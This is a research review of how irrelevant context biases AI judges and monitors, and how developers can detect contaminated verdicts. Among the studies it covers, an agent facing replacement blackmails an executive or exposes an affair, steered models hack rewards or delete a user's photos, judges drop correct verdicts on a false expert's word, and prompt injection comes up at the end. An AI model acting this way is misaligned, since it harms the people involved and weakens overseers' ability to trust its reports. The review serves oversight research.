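LongCat-Flash-Chat, a Chinese open-weight model, picked its own answer in 74.1 per cent of pairs against a baseline of 43.4 per cent, a difference (β) of 0.307. Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked its own in 19.3 per cent against a baseline of 42.2 per cent, giving a β of −0.229. Eight models significantly favoured themselves, nine significantly favoured others and three showed no significant bias either way. Judging skill did not predict a model's bias. On pairs with an obvious difference in quality, LongCat chose correctly 87 per cent of the time and Claude 84 per cent.

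Subtracting the baseline, as Yang and colleagues define it, can't remove general preferences for a style, although they say it does. The baseline counts each pair twice, with each answer in turn as the designated one, so it is half the rate at which the judge makes the same choice in both orders. A judge that likes bullet points and writes in bullet points will have a positive β even if it has no tendency to favour answers because they are its own. "Equal quality" is also a loose description, since the two scoring models differed by 0.54 points on average, more than twice the allowed gap.

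Findings also differ on how common self-preference is. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) reports that all eight judges of medical answers favoured their own, placing them on average 1.22 positions higher than the other judges did. Chae and colleagues found no self-preference on unlabelled selections after controlling for quality and severity and excluding two judges that put at least 81 per cent of their ratings on two adjacent scores. Their items had no prose style, which would explain the difference if much of the apparent self-preference is a preference for a familiar writing style.

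Yang and colleagues asked four strongly self-favouring models to make separate choices on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then took the majority choice as the verdict. This reduced β by 31.5 per cent on average. Asking for reasoning before the verdict sometimes increased β slightly.

### What the judge sees other people say

When several agents discuss a question before one of them answers, a judge may read the discussion along with the answer. If the score drops, the discussion may have made the answer worse or the judge harsher. Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026), in *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, separated these two effects. An agent answered a question, read six invented peer responses and answered again. Judges then rated the final answer with and without seeing the peer responses.

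The peers changed the agents' answers. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the agents' average score for endorsing a particular wrong answer was 14.2 per cent without peers, 9.0 per cent after six peers answered correctly and 32.6 per cent after six answered wrongly.

The peers' opinions also changed the ratings of identical answers, in opposite directions for different judges. Guerra and colleagues estimated a coefficient γ for each judge, which is positive if seeing the peers' opinions raises ratings when the peers are right and lowers them when they are wrong. On TruthfulQA, γ was +0.64 for Mistral-7B, about zero for Qwen2.5-7B and negative for the other four judges, including GPT-4o and GPT-5.4-mini. A researcher would therefore overestimate the damage done by wrong peers if the judge were Mistral and underestimate it if the judge were GPT-4o.

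Agreement among six people is usually some evidence, especially for a judge without an answer key, so a judge that rated a correct answer higher after seeing six correct peers could be reasoning well. The negative coefficients are harder to interpret, because γ does not distinguish answers that agree with the peers from answers that don't. A correct answer may look better beside six wrong ones (contrast), or the judge may accept a wrong answer because six people share it (deference). Splitting the data by agreement would help distinguish contrast from deference. In either case the judge is responding to what the peers claim, so there is little need to assume a general state of leniency or suspicion.

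### An expert's note and a judge that can check

*Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges resist other people's opinions when they can gather their own evidence. The judges could run code, query databases and inspect files after an agent had finished a task. Each judge assessed each task three times, and the majority verdict counted. It then repeated this with a note in its prompt saying that a domain expert had reviewed the work and reached the opposite conclusion.

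The false notes led judges to reverse up to 40 per cent of their correct verdicts, depending on the judge and dataset. All four judges were susceptible on all five datasets. In one case, an agent had correctly moved 200 customer records into a database. Without the note, Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked the records and passed the work with a confidence of 0.99. With the note, it ran similar checks and wrote that the evidence strongly indicated success, but failed the work with a confidence of 0.7, adding "I defer to the expert's judgment with moderate confidence."

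Deferring to an expert is sometimes right. Suppose a judge is 90 per cent sure that a task succeeded, and an expert who is right 95 per cent of the time says that it failed. If their errors are independent and the expert is equally reliable on successes and failures, the odds of success fall to 9 to 19, or about 32 per cent, and the judge should change its verdict. If the judge starts out 99 per cent sure, the odds are still 99 to 19 in favour of success, and it should keep its verdict. To go from there to 70 per cent confident of failure, as Sonnet did, it would have to believe that the expert was right about 99.6 per cent of the time, which is a lot of trust to place in an unsigned note when it could count the records itself.

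In tests on Sonnet, the note's effect depended closely on what it claimed, which suggests that the judge made a local inference from the claim rather than entering a vague state of suspicion. Asserting a fault had much more effect than asking the judge to check for it. The effect was also larger when the note used "definitely" rather than "might", and when it cited a domain expert rather than an earlier AI judge. A note that named a source but asserted nothing had about as much effect as irrelevant text of the same length.

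Brown and colleagues had three models classify the harmful flips by majority vote. One of them, Claude Opus 4.7, was also one of the four judges being tested. In 67 to 75 per cent of the two Claude judges' harmful flips, the judge investigated, reached the right conclusion and then overrode it, as in the database case. The two open-weight judges more often stopped investigating early or invented a reason to agree. The Claude judges also flipped more often when they investigated for longer, but the correlations were weak (0.21 and 0.23), and harder tasks may cause both longer investigations and more flips.

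Some flips would have happened without any note. If a judge passes an item 70 per cent of the time, a majority of three runs will fail it about 22 per cent of the time, even if an earlier majority passed it. Taking majorities reduces this noise, but the flip rates still include what remains. A second set of runs without the note would have shown how much of the effect is noise. Noise is unlikely to explain the cases where the judge cites the expert as its reason.

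Telling Sonnet that earlier reviews might be unreliable, and that it should reach its own conclusion, cut the share of right verdicts that a false note overturned from 18 to 5 per cent. It also cut the share of wrong verdicts that a true note corrected from 30 to 12 per cent. If a judge is right 80 per cent of the time unaided, notes that always contradict it would spoil about 14 verdicts in 100 and correct 6. With the warning, they would spoil 4 and correct about 2. Guerra and colleagues suggest that judges could instead rate an answer before seeing other opinions, then report whether those opinions change the rating. A program can do this with two separate calls, and someone can look at the evidence again if the verdicts differ.

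## Emotion-like states and trained character

An emotion-like state in a language model is a representation of an emotion concept, such as anger or calm, that affects the model's behaviour. The term does not imply that the model feels anything. Such a state could bias many judgments, whereas an expert's note concerns only one item. For example, if an angry email left an AI judge in a hostile state, the judge might give lower marks to every essay that followed.

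These representations are useful to a model because it first learns by predicting text that people wrote. For example, an angry customer's next sentence is easier to predict if the model represents the anger.

### Directions for 171 emotions

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for such representations in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They listed 171 emotion words and had the model write 1,200 one-paragraph stories for each, in which a character experiences the emotion. They recorded the activations from the fiftieth token of each story onwards and averaged them over all the stories for one emotion. The direction for an emotion e is then roughly

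v = m(e) − m,

where m(e) is that average and m is the average across all the emotions. Finally, they removed the components that varied most in emotionally neutral text, because these sometimes made a direction respond to things unrelated to emotion.

The directions respond to the meaning of a situation as well as to emotional words. In one test, a cheerful user said a dose of Tylenol had cured their pain and asked for help getting more. Changing the dose from 1,000 to a dangerous 8,000 milligrams raised the reading for "terrified", although the user sounded just as happy.

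The directions differed most in how pleasant the emotion is, which accounted for 26 per cent of the variation among them. A second component, close to intensity, accounted for 15 per cent. Correcting for "bad mood" in general would therefore miss much of what distinguishes fear from anger or sadness.

### Steering preferences and behaviour

To test whether the directions affect behaviour, Sofroniew and colleagues asked the model to choose between pairs of 64 activities, which ranged from being trusted with something important to helping defraud elderly people. They converted the choices into Elo scores, as in chess, where

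P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((E(B) − E(A)) / 400))

and E is an activity's score. They then steered half of the activities with each of 35 emotion directions. Steering with "blissful" raised an activity's score by 212 points on average, and "hostile" lowered it by 303. By the formula, an activity that used to win half its comparisons with an equally rated rival would win 77 per cent of them after the first change and 15 per cent after the second.

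The effects of steering with the 35 directions closely followed (r = 0.85) how well each direction's reading had predicted the model's preferences before any steering. A push this strong, about half the typical size of the activations, could disturb the model at random, but random disturbance would not produce that pattern.

These preferences are only limited evidence of how a mood would affect a judge. The researchers added the direction only at the words that named the steered activity, so only that option took on a blissful or hostile colouring. A mood would presumably colour both options, and much of its effect on the choice between them could cancel out.

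A second experiment came closer, because the steering continued throughout the task. An AI agent read company emails and learned that it was about to be replaced and that the executive in charge was having an affair. Without steering, the agent blackmailed the executive 22 per cent of the time. Steering towards "desperate" raised the rate substantially and steering towards "calm" lowered it, with pushes of no more than a tenth of the activations' typical size. The researchers used an early version of Sonnet 4.5 because the final version too often recognised the scenario as a test. The strongest push away from "calm" often led the agent to email the whole company about the affair, which the grading did not count as blackmail, so a steering experiment that tracks only one measure can miss other harmful changes in behaviour.

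Sofroniew and colleagues also report causal effects on sycophancy and on reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored. All of these experiments measure the model's behaviour as an assistant or agent. Steering a judge towards desperation might make it harsher, more lenient or merely careless, and it is hard to predict which from a higher blackmail rate.

An active emotion direction does not prove contamination either. In another transcript, a user asked for ways to increase spending by young, low-income players of a game with gambling-like features. The "anger" direction was active while the model worked out what was wrong with the request, before refusing it. A judge assessing the same request might need that representation, so removing it to make the judge neutral could make the judge worse at recognising harm.

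### Whether a mood lasts

Sofroniew and colleagues found that emotion representations are mostly local. They track the emotion that matters for the text the model is reading or is about to write. When a user wrote a frantic message, for example, the "calm" direction was inactive on the user's words and active on the model's reply. Readings at the colon just before a reply predicted the reply's emotion better (r = 0.87) than readings at the end of the user's message (r = 0.59). A judge could therefore represent anger while it reads an angry email and something quite different when it gives its verdict, so the email may do less damage than it would if its effect lasted.

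Some emotional context did carry forward. Two prompts described a marriage as going well or badly, then continued with the same sentence about an anniversary party. In the later layers, the "happy" reading stayed slightly different over the identical words, and the difference grew at the start of the model's reply. But the state of a marriage is relevant to advice about the party, whereas a lost parcel is irrelevant to an essay, so a model may not keep information about the parcel available in the same way.

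The researchers also searched directly for a lasting state by training a classifier on dialogues in which a character's emotion was openly expressed, hidden or unrelated to the topic. It picked the right one of 15 emotions 39 to 83 per cent of the time, depending on the type of dialogue, compared with about 7 per cent for guessing. But the passages in ordinary documents that activated it most had little emotional content, so it had probably learned quirks of the training dialogues.

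Sofroniew and colleagues conclude that a lasting state, if there is one, either is more complicated than a direction or exists only implicitly, in information that the model can retrieve through attention. They saw emotions return in this way when a text mentioned two people with different emotions and later referred back to one of them. That person's emotion became active again. An email's influence on a judge could likewise disappear and come back, so a low reading between two essays would not show that the second was safe from it. Starting a new call without the email would remove the influence whichever form the state takes.

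Emotion directions can also respond to a model's own situation. In a long coding session, the "desperate" reading rose when the model noted that it had used 501,000 tokens and still had work left. Monitors that read very long transcripts could show a similar rise, though nobody has shown that this affects their verdicts.

### Emotional prompts, narrators and users

Earlier experiments induced emotion using only the prompt. In 2023 Julian Coda-Forno and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 text meant to induce anxiety and found that it then showed more bias on a test of attitudes such as racism and ableism. GPT-3.5 is far behind current models, so the result is mainly of historical interest.

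*Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (Saim and Jiang, 2026) tested seven newer models on moral questions. One set contained 4,678 contested situations from a forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. GPT-5.1 rewrote each situation in two versions, one with a positive emotion and one with a negative emotion. For example, a narrator who had bought a puppy from a breeder did so "feeling joy" in one version and "feeling remorse" in the other. The models rated how acceptable each version was from 1 to 7.

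Positive emotions generally raised the ratings and negative ones lowered them. Qwen-3-8B, a small model, had the largest average shifts in both directions, +1.21 and −1.15 points. The shifts were much smaller in GPT-5.1 and Gemini-3-Flash, and positive emotions even lowered Gemini's ratings slightly. Human annotators showed no such systematic shifts.

In a second set, each group contained two reasonable claims, such as expecting a partner to pay for dinner because it is your birthday, and two unreasonable ones, such as expecting him to pay because you cheated on him. All four claims were paired with the same emotion, yet the models rated the unreasonable pair above the reasonable pair in up to 20 per cent of cases. A mood that shifted every rating equally could not reverse their order, so at least part of the effect must depend on how the emotion combines with the particular claim.

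This fits a local inference better than a mood. The design also points that way, since the emotion belongs to the narrator and is part of the item. Remorse often raised acceptability even though it is a negative emotion, perhaps because it suggests that the narrator recognises a wrong. By the definition of contamination used here, the two versions are different items. A test for a state in the judge would need to take the emotion from an unrelated passage and keep the moral situation the same.

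Shin, Han and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Emotional Context on Large Language Models' Endorsement*, put the emotion in the conversation rather than in the item. Simulated users with weak evidence for their plans told six commercial models that they were about to quit a job, for example to write full-time with 500 followers and about $75 a month in income. Each user gave the facts in one message, over several neutral messages, or over several messages that also expressed distress. An AI judge then scored how strongly the model endorsed the plan, from 0 to 100.

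The average was 12.2 for one message, 18.6 for several neutral messages and 31.5 with distress. The effect of distress varied between models, as the table shows.

| Model | Neutral | Distressed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 25.0 | 47.6 | +22.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 48.3 | 68.1 | +19.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13.2 | 27.9 | +14.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 8.0 | 21.2 | +13.2 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 7.1 | 17.5 | +10.4 |
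| Claude Opus 4.8 | 10.1 | 6.9 | −3.1 |

The changes were statistically significant for every model except Opus, which tended to respond to signs of vulnerability with more caution. Each model had 18 conversations per condition, so the exact sizes of the changes are uncertain, especially for the two Gemini models.

The endorsement score also mixes advice with tone. It adds up eight items worth 0 to 4 points each, including praise, a supportive tone and warnings about risk. If a model were one point warmer on each of the four positive items and gave the same warnings, its score would rise by 4/32, or 12.5 points, which is nearly all of the average effect of 12.9. A kinder tone towards a distressed person is often appropriate. Scores for the warnings alone would show whether the models also became less willing to point out risks, which would be more like a judge overlooking a fault.

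### Sympathy in legal decisions

Legal experiments come closer to judging, because the model has to apply a standard to a case and an irrelevant detail can arouse sympathy. *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026) gave GPT-4o a fictional war crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in a previous study. The defendant had either worked for reconciliation after the war or mocked the tribunal, and an earlier ruling supported either upholding or overturning his conviction. The human judges were about 35 percentage points more likely to uphold the conviction when the defendant was unsympathetic, although with so few judges the plausible range is 8 to 61 points. GPT-4o was about 6 points less likely to do so, which could be due to chance. When the defendant was sympathetic but the earlier ruling supported his conviction, GPT-4o upheld it in all 25 runs, while most human judges overturned it.

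GPT-4o could not fit all the documents into its context, so it read summaries of the longest ones. Posner and Saran suggest that the summaries may have removed the sympathetic details, but this seems unlikely because, by their own description, those details appeared only in the agreed facts and the briefs, which GPT-4o received in full. Still, models that read everything gave less consistent results. Four such models were each run at two settings. Sympathy had an effect in four of the eight runs, and in one of those four the model was harsher on the sympathetic defendant. Gemini 3 Pro, the newest model tested, showed no effect.

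Posner and Saran also tried to make GPT-4o behave more like the human judges. Telling it to consider sympathy had no effect, but asking it to act as a legal scholar and assess whether the trial court had decided correctly did (p = 0.012). This prompt is the closest to AI oversight, since the model was reviewing someone else's decision. However, they tried about six prompt changes, and the chance that at least one of six would give a result this strong by luck is about 7 per cent. The direction of the effect is also unclear. According to the paper's text, GPT-4o in the scholar role was more likely to endorse the conviction of the sympathetic defendant, which is the opposite of what the human judges did, yet Posner and Saran interpret the result as bringing GPT-4o closer to the judges.

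A second study, *Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026), used a more ordinary case. A driver had injured his passenger, and the judge had to decide which of two states' laws applied. One state capped damages at $250,000 and the other allowed the full $750,000. Different versions of the case made either the driver or the passenger more sympathetic, for instance a paramedic instead of a drug dealer. GPT-5 reached the legally correct answer in all 200 runs, and none of the eight models tested showed an effect of sympathy. The 61 human judges weren't swayed by it either, but they followed the law only 52 per cent of the time.

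This is the best evidence that emotionally loaded details need not affect a capable model's verdict. But the case was also easy for GPT-5, which limits what the experiment could detect. Suppose GPT-5 gave the correct answer a probability of 0.999, and sympathy for the other side lowered logit(p) by 1, as the stray email did in the earlier example. The probability would fall only to 0.997, and 100 runs would most likely contain no error, even though the same shift would change the verdict in many close cases.

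Some weaker models followed the law less consistently, which left more room for sympathy to change their decisions. o4-mini followed it in 79 per cent of runs and Llama 4 Maverick in 75 per cent, but sympathy did not affect them either. Llama 4 Maverick tended to avoid the cap on damages, as the human judges had. Posner and Saran suggest that this tendency may reflect a view, common in legal writing, that such caps are unjust. A model can therefore be unaffected by a party's personal story and still depart from the rule it is supposed to apply.

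### Trained character

Developers also train models to have a particular character, a stable set of values and ways of responding. This character is present in every call, so researchers can detect its effect only by comparing models with different training.

In *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?*, Garg (2026) had models with different trained characters score the same stories and found that the judge's character shifted the scores. The judges might differ only in how harshly they score, or they might also rank the stories differently.

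Garg's experiment is also relevant to choosing a monitor. Models can predict their own behaviour better than other models can, so a model built on the same base as the agent might make the best monitor, but it might also share the agent's values and blind spots. In the experiment, judges favoured stories by their own character or model family only slightly, and belonging to the same family as the author did not help a judge recognise the author's character. The experiment does not resolve the concern about shared blind spots, because stories give a judge few chances to overlook dangerous behaviour.

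Trained character may also weaken outside the setting that produced it. The LessWrong forum post *character trained models can struggle to generalise* re-examined three small models that Maiya and colleagues had trained into 11 personas each. A classifier identified the persona from chat replies with a score of about 0.86 to 0.95, where 1 is perfect. When the same models wrote emails during agent tasks, the score fell to between 0.29 and 0.55. The personas may have faded, but the drop could also have occurred because the classifier had learned from chat and business emails leave less room for personality. A judge that returns a single number has even less room to show personality, so a developer would have to look for its character in the pattern of its scores.

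A model can also move away from its default character during a conversation. In *The Assistant Axis*, from January 2026, Christina Lu and colleagues found a direction in several open-weight models that tracks how closely a model keeps to its usual assistant persona. Conversations with emotionally vulnerable users, or about the model's own nature, tended to move models away from that persona, while practical tasks such as coding kept them close to it. Grading resembles the practical tasks, so a judge that scores essays probably drifts little. It is less clear whether a monitor that reads hours of emotional conversation would drift, since it doesn't take part in the conversation.

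### An experiment on judges

Most of these studies test advice, moral opinions or a model's own behavior, not oversight verdicts. The legal experiments do test verdicts, but they vary the details of the case, not the judge's internal state. Steering a judge's internal state while it does its normal work would directly test whether that state biases its verdicts.

The researchers would need a judge whose activations they can change and a set of items with trusted labels, many of them close to the threshold. They would use stories unrelated to grading to find directions for emotions such as "hostile", "calm" and "desperate". They would then steer the judge on the instructions before the item and on the verdict, but not on the item itself. Steering on the item would repeat the preference experiment, in which the emotion affected how the model read the thing being judged. As controls, they would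 use random directions of the same size and directions for concepts unrelated to emotion. They would also ask the judge simple questions about each item's content to check that it still understands the item.

Suppose that steering changes 5 per cent of all items from pass to fail and 2 per cent from fail to pass. The test would then need only about 600 items, each judged with and without steering, for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the net shift of 3 points. The researchers should also report how well the judge separates good items from bad ones, because a hostile judge might catch more faults by failing more items overall. For a reward model, they would compare several responses to the same prompt, because under GRPO a shift matters only if it differs between those responses.

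Even a clear effect would only show that an emotion direction can change verdicts. To test whether ordinary context changes them through the same direction, the researchers could place either an angry email or a neutral one of the same length before each item. If the angry email changed verdicts, they could remove its effect on the "hostile" direction and run the judge again. If the verdicts then returned to normal, and removing a random direction did not have the same result, that would be good evidence that the email biased the judge through the hostile state. If the verdicts did not return to normal, the email would be acting in some other way, and correcting the hostile state would not remove the bias.

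## Detecting a contaminated judgment

A developer who runs an AI judge needs to find the ordinary verdicts that something irrelevant has changed. The developer can have the judge evaluate the same item again in a different context, read its written reasoning, ask it what influenced the verdict, or examine its activations.

| Method | Access it needs | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
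| Judging the item again | Input and output text, extra calls | Effects of any context the developer thinks to change | Biases present in both contexts |
| Reading the reasoning | The judge's full written reasoning | Influences the judge mentions | Influences it leaves out |
| Asking the judge | Input and output text | Influences the judge can notice and will report | Nearly all injected pain states in the models tested |
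| Reading activations | The model's internals, labelled examples | States like those in the examples | Unfamiliar states |

### Judging the same item again

The most direct test for contamination is to compare verdicts on the same item in two equally informative contexts. The judge evaluates each item twice, once with only the rubric and once with the suspect text added. Each item serves as its own control, so differences in quality between items cannot explain a change. Gupta and colleagues used this design to test the effect of threats of retraining.

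Judges also change some decisions for trivial reasons, so the test needs a baseline. Suppose a school wants to know whether an angry email about a lost parcel affects its AI judge. In clean calls, with no email, the judge passes 600 of 1,000 essays. The school then has it judge all 1,000 three more times, once with a reworded instruction, once with a neutral email of the same length, and once with the angry email. These invented results show what the school might find.

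| Change to the prompt | Pass to fail | Fail to pass | Flip rate | Change in pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reworded instruction | 26 | 24 | 5.0% | −0.2 points |
| Neutral email | 33 | 29 | 6.2% | −0.4 points |
| Angry email | 70 | 30 | 10.0% | −4.0 points |

The angry email flips 10 per cent of decisions, but a neutral email flips 6.2 per cent, so the anger accounts for about 3.8 points. To check whether the flips lean one way, the school can use McNemar's test, which looks only at the items that flipped:

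(b − c)² / (b + c)

Here b is the number of passes that became fails and c is the number of fails that became passes. The result for the angry email is 16, and chance would produce a value that large less than once in 10,000 tries. The result for the neutral email is 0.26, which chance could easily produce.

Grading the same essays with and without the email makes the test much more sensitive. If the school had used a different set of 1,000 essays for each condition, a four-point fall would have had a margin of error of about 4.3 points and could easily have been luck. Pairing the essays reduces the margin to about 1.9 points.

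McNemar's test doesn't detect flips that cancel out. If 50 essays had flipped in each direction, the test statistic would be zero even though the email had changed a tenth of the decisions, so the school also needs the flip rate. If the judge's provider reveals token probabilities, the school can also compare expected ratings to find shifts too small to flip a decision.

Contamination is harder to detect in a single verdict. When rewording alone flips 5 per cent of decisions, one flip proves little. The developer can instead test 20 trivially different wordings, each with and without the email. If the judge passes the essay 18 times without the email and 7 times with it, the added text almost certainly caused the difference.

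Rejudging misses a bias that affects both calls equally, such as the extra harshness of a new version. A developer can detect that kind of bias only with items that have trusted scores. Rejudging also requires someone to suspect the right piece of context, and a monitor's transcript may contain thousands of passages. Many of them are evidence about the agent, so deleting one can change what the monitor ought to conclude. Replacing the passage with an equally informative one would be a fairer test, but writing such replacements takes skill.

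### Reading the written reasoning

Many judges write an explanation before they give a verdict, and sometimes the explanation shows that the judgment is contaminated. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed correct work in Brown and colleagues' experiment, it wrote that it was deferring to the expert.

A cue can change a judge's verdict without being mentioned in its reasoning. Suppose an essay has a lively opening and a muddled third paragraph. Without an angry email in its context, the judge writes mostly about the opening and passes the essay. With the email, it writes mostly about the third paragraph and fails the essay. Everything in both explanations is true, and someone who read only the second would find nothing wrong with it. The email affected which true points the judge wrote down, and the task didn't require the judge to mention the email. Gupta and colleagues' keyword search found no mention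 of the threats in a judge's reasoning, but that result is compatible with a large effect or with none.

A mention does not prove influence either, because a judge that writes "I will ignore the email" may or may not succeed. Comparing the explanations from a clean call and an altered call is more informative, since it can show the emphasis moving from merits to faults. But this requires having the item judged twice, and the developer can then compare the verdicts directly.

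Written reasoning may also become less useful. The UK AI Security Institute concluded in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that frontier models are losing several of the properties that oversight depends on. One reason, according to OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), is that better base models can solve more problems without writing out any reasoning, which would leave less of a judge's reasoning to inspect.

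### Asking the judge

A developer could also ask the judge whether the email affected its score. To answer correctly, the judge would have to notice a change in its own processing and report it. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (Ferrara, 2026) tested whether models can do this when a state is strong enough to change their behaviour.

Ferrara used a direction, found in earlier work by Tagliabue, Dung and Berg, that separates descriptions of pain from those of fear, sadness and other unpleasant states. Like the emotion directions in Claude, it does not show that a model feels anything. Ferrara steered three open-weight models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B, with this direction while they read a neutral task and wrote an answer. In a new turn, the models had to say whether anything had changed and choose one of five options: pain, sadness, fear, a push with no emotional character,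 or nothing. Ferrara used 120 tasks, three wordings of the question and four steering strengths. He also tested versions of the two Qwen models that were further trained not to deny feelings.

Ferrara used sham runs, with no steering, to measure how often a model reported a change when there was none. Steering along random directions, scaled to disturb the output as much as the pain direction did, tested whether a model was only noticing disruption. Steering also changes what a model writes, so the model could guess from its own odd answer that something had happened. To measure how often such guesses would be correct, Ferrara showed the same altered transcript to the model without steering and asked the same question. Only a higher rate of correct reports under steering suggests that the model detected the state itself.

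The models almost never named pain. Qwen2.5-32B never named it in 2,880 trials with the pain direction. Without the extra training, it answered in all 17,640 of its reports that nothing had changed. The smaller models named pain in only one of 36 combinations of model, wording and strength. In that combination, Llama named it in 4 of 120 trials, and in 3 of the same 120 trials when it could use only the altered text.

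In these runs, the steering did not act on the words of the report, so Ferrara repeated the test with the steering left on during the question and the answer. At about the strength used in the original work, the unmodified models still mostly answered that nothing had changed: Llama in 93.6 per cent of reports, Qwen2.5-7B in 78.1 per cent and Qwen2.5-32B in all of them. At two and a half times that strength, Llama named pain in 37.8 per cent of reports. In another control, the steered Llama described the tone of a neutral passage by someone else and named pain 38.3 per cent of the time. The steering therefore seems to have affected whatever Llama wrote about emotion, rather than helping it report a change in its own state.

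The models' activations still contained the state. Just before a model reported, a probe could tell pain from sadness with 98 to 100 per cent accuracy, compared with 58 to 77 per cent when only the altered text was available. The state also affected behaviour. Given a choice between deleting a user's photographs and turning on a desk lamp, Qwen2.5-32B deleted the photographs in 80 to 83 per cent of trials under the pain direction and 16 to 29 per cent under the sadness direction.

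The label "pain" may explain some of the models' failure to report the state. When Llama completed prompts ending in "I feel:", the pain direction produced words such as "guilty" and "worthless" but never words for physical pain, so a model in that state might reasonably not choose "pain" from a list. But the label doesn't explain why the models kept answering that nothing had changed.

Training can help models report injected states, but only to a limited extent. A small add-on trained on these states let the models name them in essentially every held-out trial, but its accuracy was only 0 to 6 per cent for states outside its training. The extra training against denying feelings did not help. With one wording, it led Qwen2.5-7B to report "a pattern with no emotional character" in at least 90 per cent of trials, including the sham runs.

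All three models are old and fairly small, and newer models may do better, as Claude Opus 4 did with injected concepts. Ferrara also did not test whether a judge can tell how much a visible email changed its score. For now, a judge's report that the email made no difference is weak evidence that it made none.

### Finding a bias in the activations

Ferrara's probe detected a state that a researcher had injected. Xu and colleagues looked for the trace that a piece of text leaves when it biases a score. They applied seven kinds of cue, each in a favourable and an unfavourable version, to answers to 4,500 questions from nine benchmarks. Four kinds added a note about the answer's source, other reviewers' opinions, how carefully the author had revised it, or the author's social group, without changing the answer itself. The other three changed the answer's length, tone or citations.

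Seven judges scored the answers from 1 to 10. Unfavourable cues lowered every judge's average score, by between 0.36 points for GPT-4.1 and 0.94 for Qwen3-14B. Favourable cues had much smaller effects overall. Llama-3.1-8B's average fell from 5.84 to 4.28 when a note said that most reviewers had found the response unhelpful. The average also fell, to 5.38, when the note said that 92 per cent had found the response helpful, so the judge was not simply adopting the reviewers' opinion.

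Xu and colleagues estimated each cue's direction from answers whose score had changed by at least two points. The activation differences between altered and original answers varied along several directions. One component accounted for 39 to 47 per cent of the variation, and five together accounted for 83 to 89 per cent.

They then steered Llama by adding the main direction for each cue to its activations for unaltered answers. They chose the strength that shifted the scores most without producing too many invalid scores or reordering the answers too much. The table gives the size of the shift for four unfavourable cues, measured by roughly how many points the average score had to move.

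| Cue | The cue itself | Its own direction | Other cues' directions | Random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers' opinions | 1.66 | 3.43 | 1.38 | 0.31 |
| Author's social group | 1.45 | 2.65 | 1.04 | 0.28 |
| Citations | 0.78 | 1.62 | 0.71 | 0.21 |
| Revision | 0.59 | 1.13 | 0.51 | 0.18 |

A cue's own direction had 6 to 11 times as much effect as random directions of the same size. For three of the cues, subtracting the direction removed 52 to 62 per cent of the gap between the biased scores and the original ones. It still removed 45 to 54 per cent when Xu and colleagues estimated the direction on some answers and used it to correct the scores of others.

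### What the steering establishes

These results show that the directions can change scores, which is all Xu and colleagues claim. The results are weaker evidence that the cues themselves work through those directions, because the cues could affect scores in some other way.

The table gives one reason for caution: steering moved scores about twice as far as the cues did, because the researchers chose the strength that gave the largest shift. A closer test would take an answer with a cue and reset only its activations along the direction to their values without the cue. If the score returned to normal, the cue would have affected it through that direction. Subtracting the direction recovered little more than half of the gap, even at a strength tuned to restore the scores, so the cues may also affect scores in other ways.

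Another reason is how Xu and colleagues chose their examples. They estimated the directions only from answers whose score had moved by two points or more, and they read the activations just before the judge wrote the score. Each unfavourable direction therefore probably includes a general component for "this score will be low", which would lower scores whatever the cue. For three of the four cues in the table, steering worked best in the model's last layer. Little computation remains between that layer and the verdict, so steering there comes close to lowering the score directly.

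The other cues' directions had about two fifths of the effect of the matching cue's direction, which suggests that each direction is partly general and partly specific to its cue. Random directions are a much weaker control, because a random direction in a space with thousands of dimensions is unlikely to be related to scores.

Another useful control would be a direction estimated from answers that lost points for a real mistake. If subtracting the bias direction also raised the scores of answers with real mistakes, the correction would make the judge lenient as well as less biased. Xu and colleagues tested the subtraction only on answers whose scores they already knew a cue had lowered.

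It is also debatable whether these cues contaminate the judgment in the sense used here. The prompt places each cue inside the response the judge rates, so the cue is part of the item. An added note could count as context, because the answer itself stays the same, but a note that 87 per cent of reviewers found the answer unhelpful is some evidence about its quality. The published prompt templates have a space for the answer but none for the question. If the judge never saw the question, the reviewers' opinion may have been among the best evidence it had. An unrelated email placed before the answer would be a cleaner test.

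### Predicting which scores will be wrong

A developer can catch a bias without knowing how it works, as long as the judge's activations predict which scores it has affected. Xu and colleagues trained a linear predictor to identify answers whose score had dropped by at least one point because of a cue. Its inputs measured how far the judge's activations lay along the bias directions in each layer.

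The predictor's AUC (also called AUROC) is the chance that it gives a random degraded score a higher suspicion rating than a random fair one. It reached 0.82 on three benchmarks not used in its training, while GPT-4o-mini, which read only the answer's text, reached about 0.63. A more flexible predictor did better on the benchmarks used in training (0.90 against 0.87) but fell to 0.75 on the new ones, apparently because it had learned details specific to the training benchmarks.

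Detecting that an answer contained a cue was much easier, with an AUC of 0.97. But many cues do not change the score, so a cue detector would also flag many fair verdicts.

The gap between 0.82 and 0.63 probably overstates the advantage of activations. The linear predictor learned from thousands of labelled examples, whereas GPT-4o-mini had none. A text classifier trained on the same examples might well have learned to recognise a note about unhappy reviewers. The test benchmarks were new, but the kinds of cue were the same as in training, so it is unknown how the predictor would handle a different kind, such as an angry email.

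### Comparing activations before and after reading

Another approach, developed to detect prompt injection, compares a model's activations before and after it reads outside text. Prompt injection is an attack that hides instructions in text a model will read, such as a web page. In *Get my drift?*, Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2024) recorded activations at the end of the user's request and again after the model had also read some outside text, then subtracted the first set from the second. Text that contains only information should leave the model's task unchanged, so the difference might show whether a hidden instruction had changed it.

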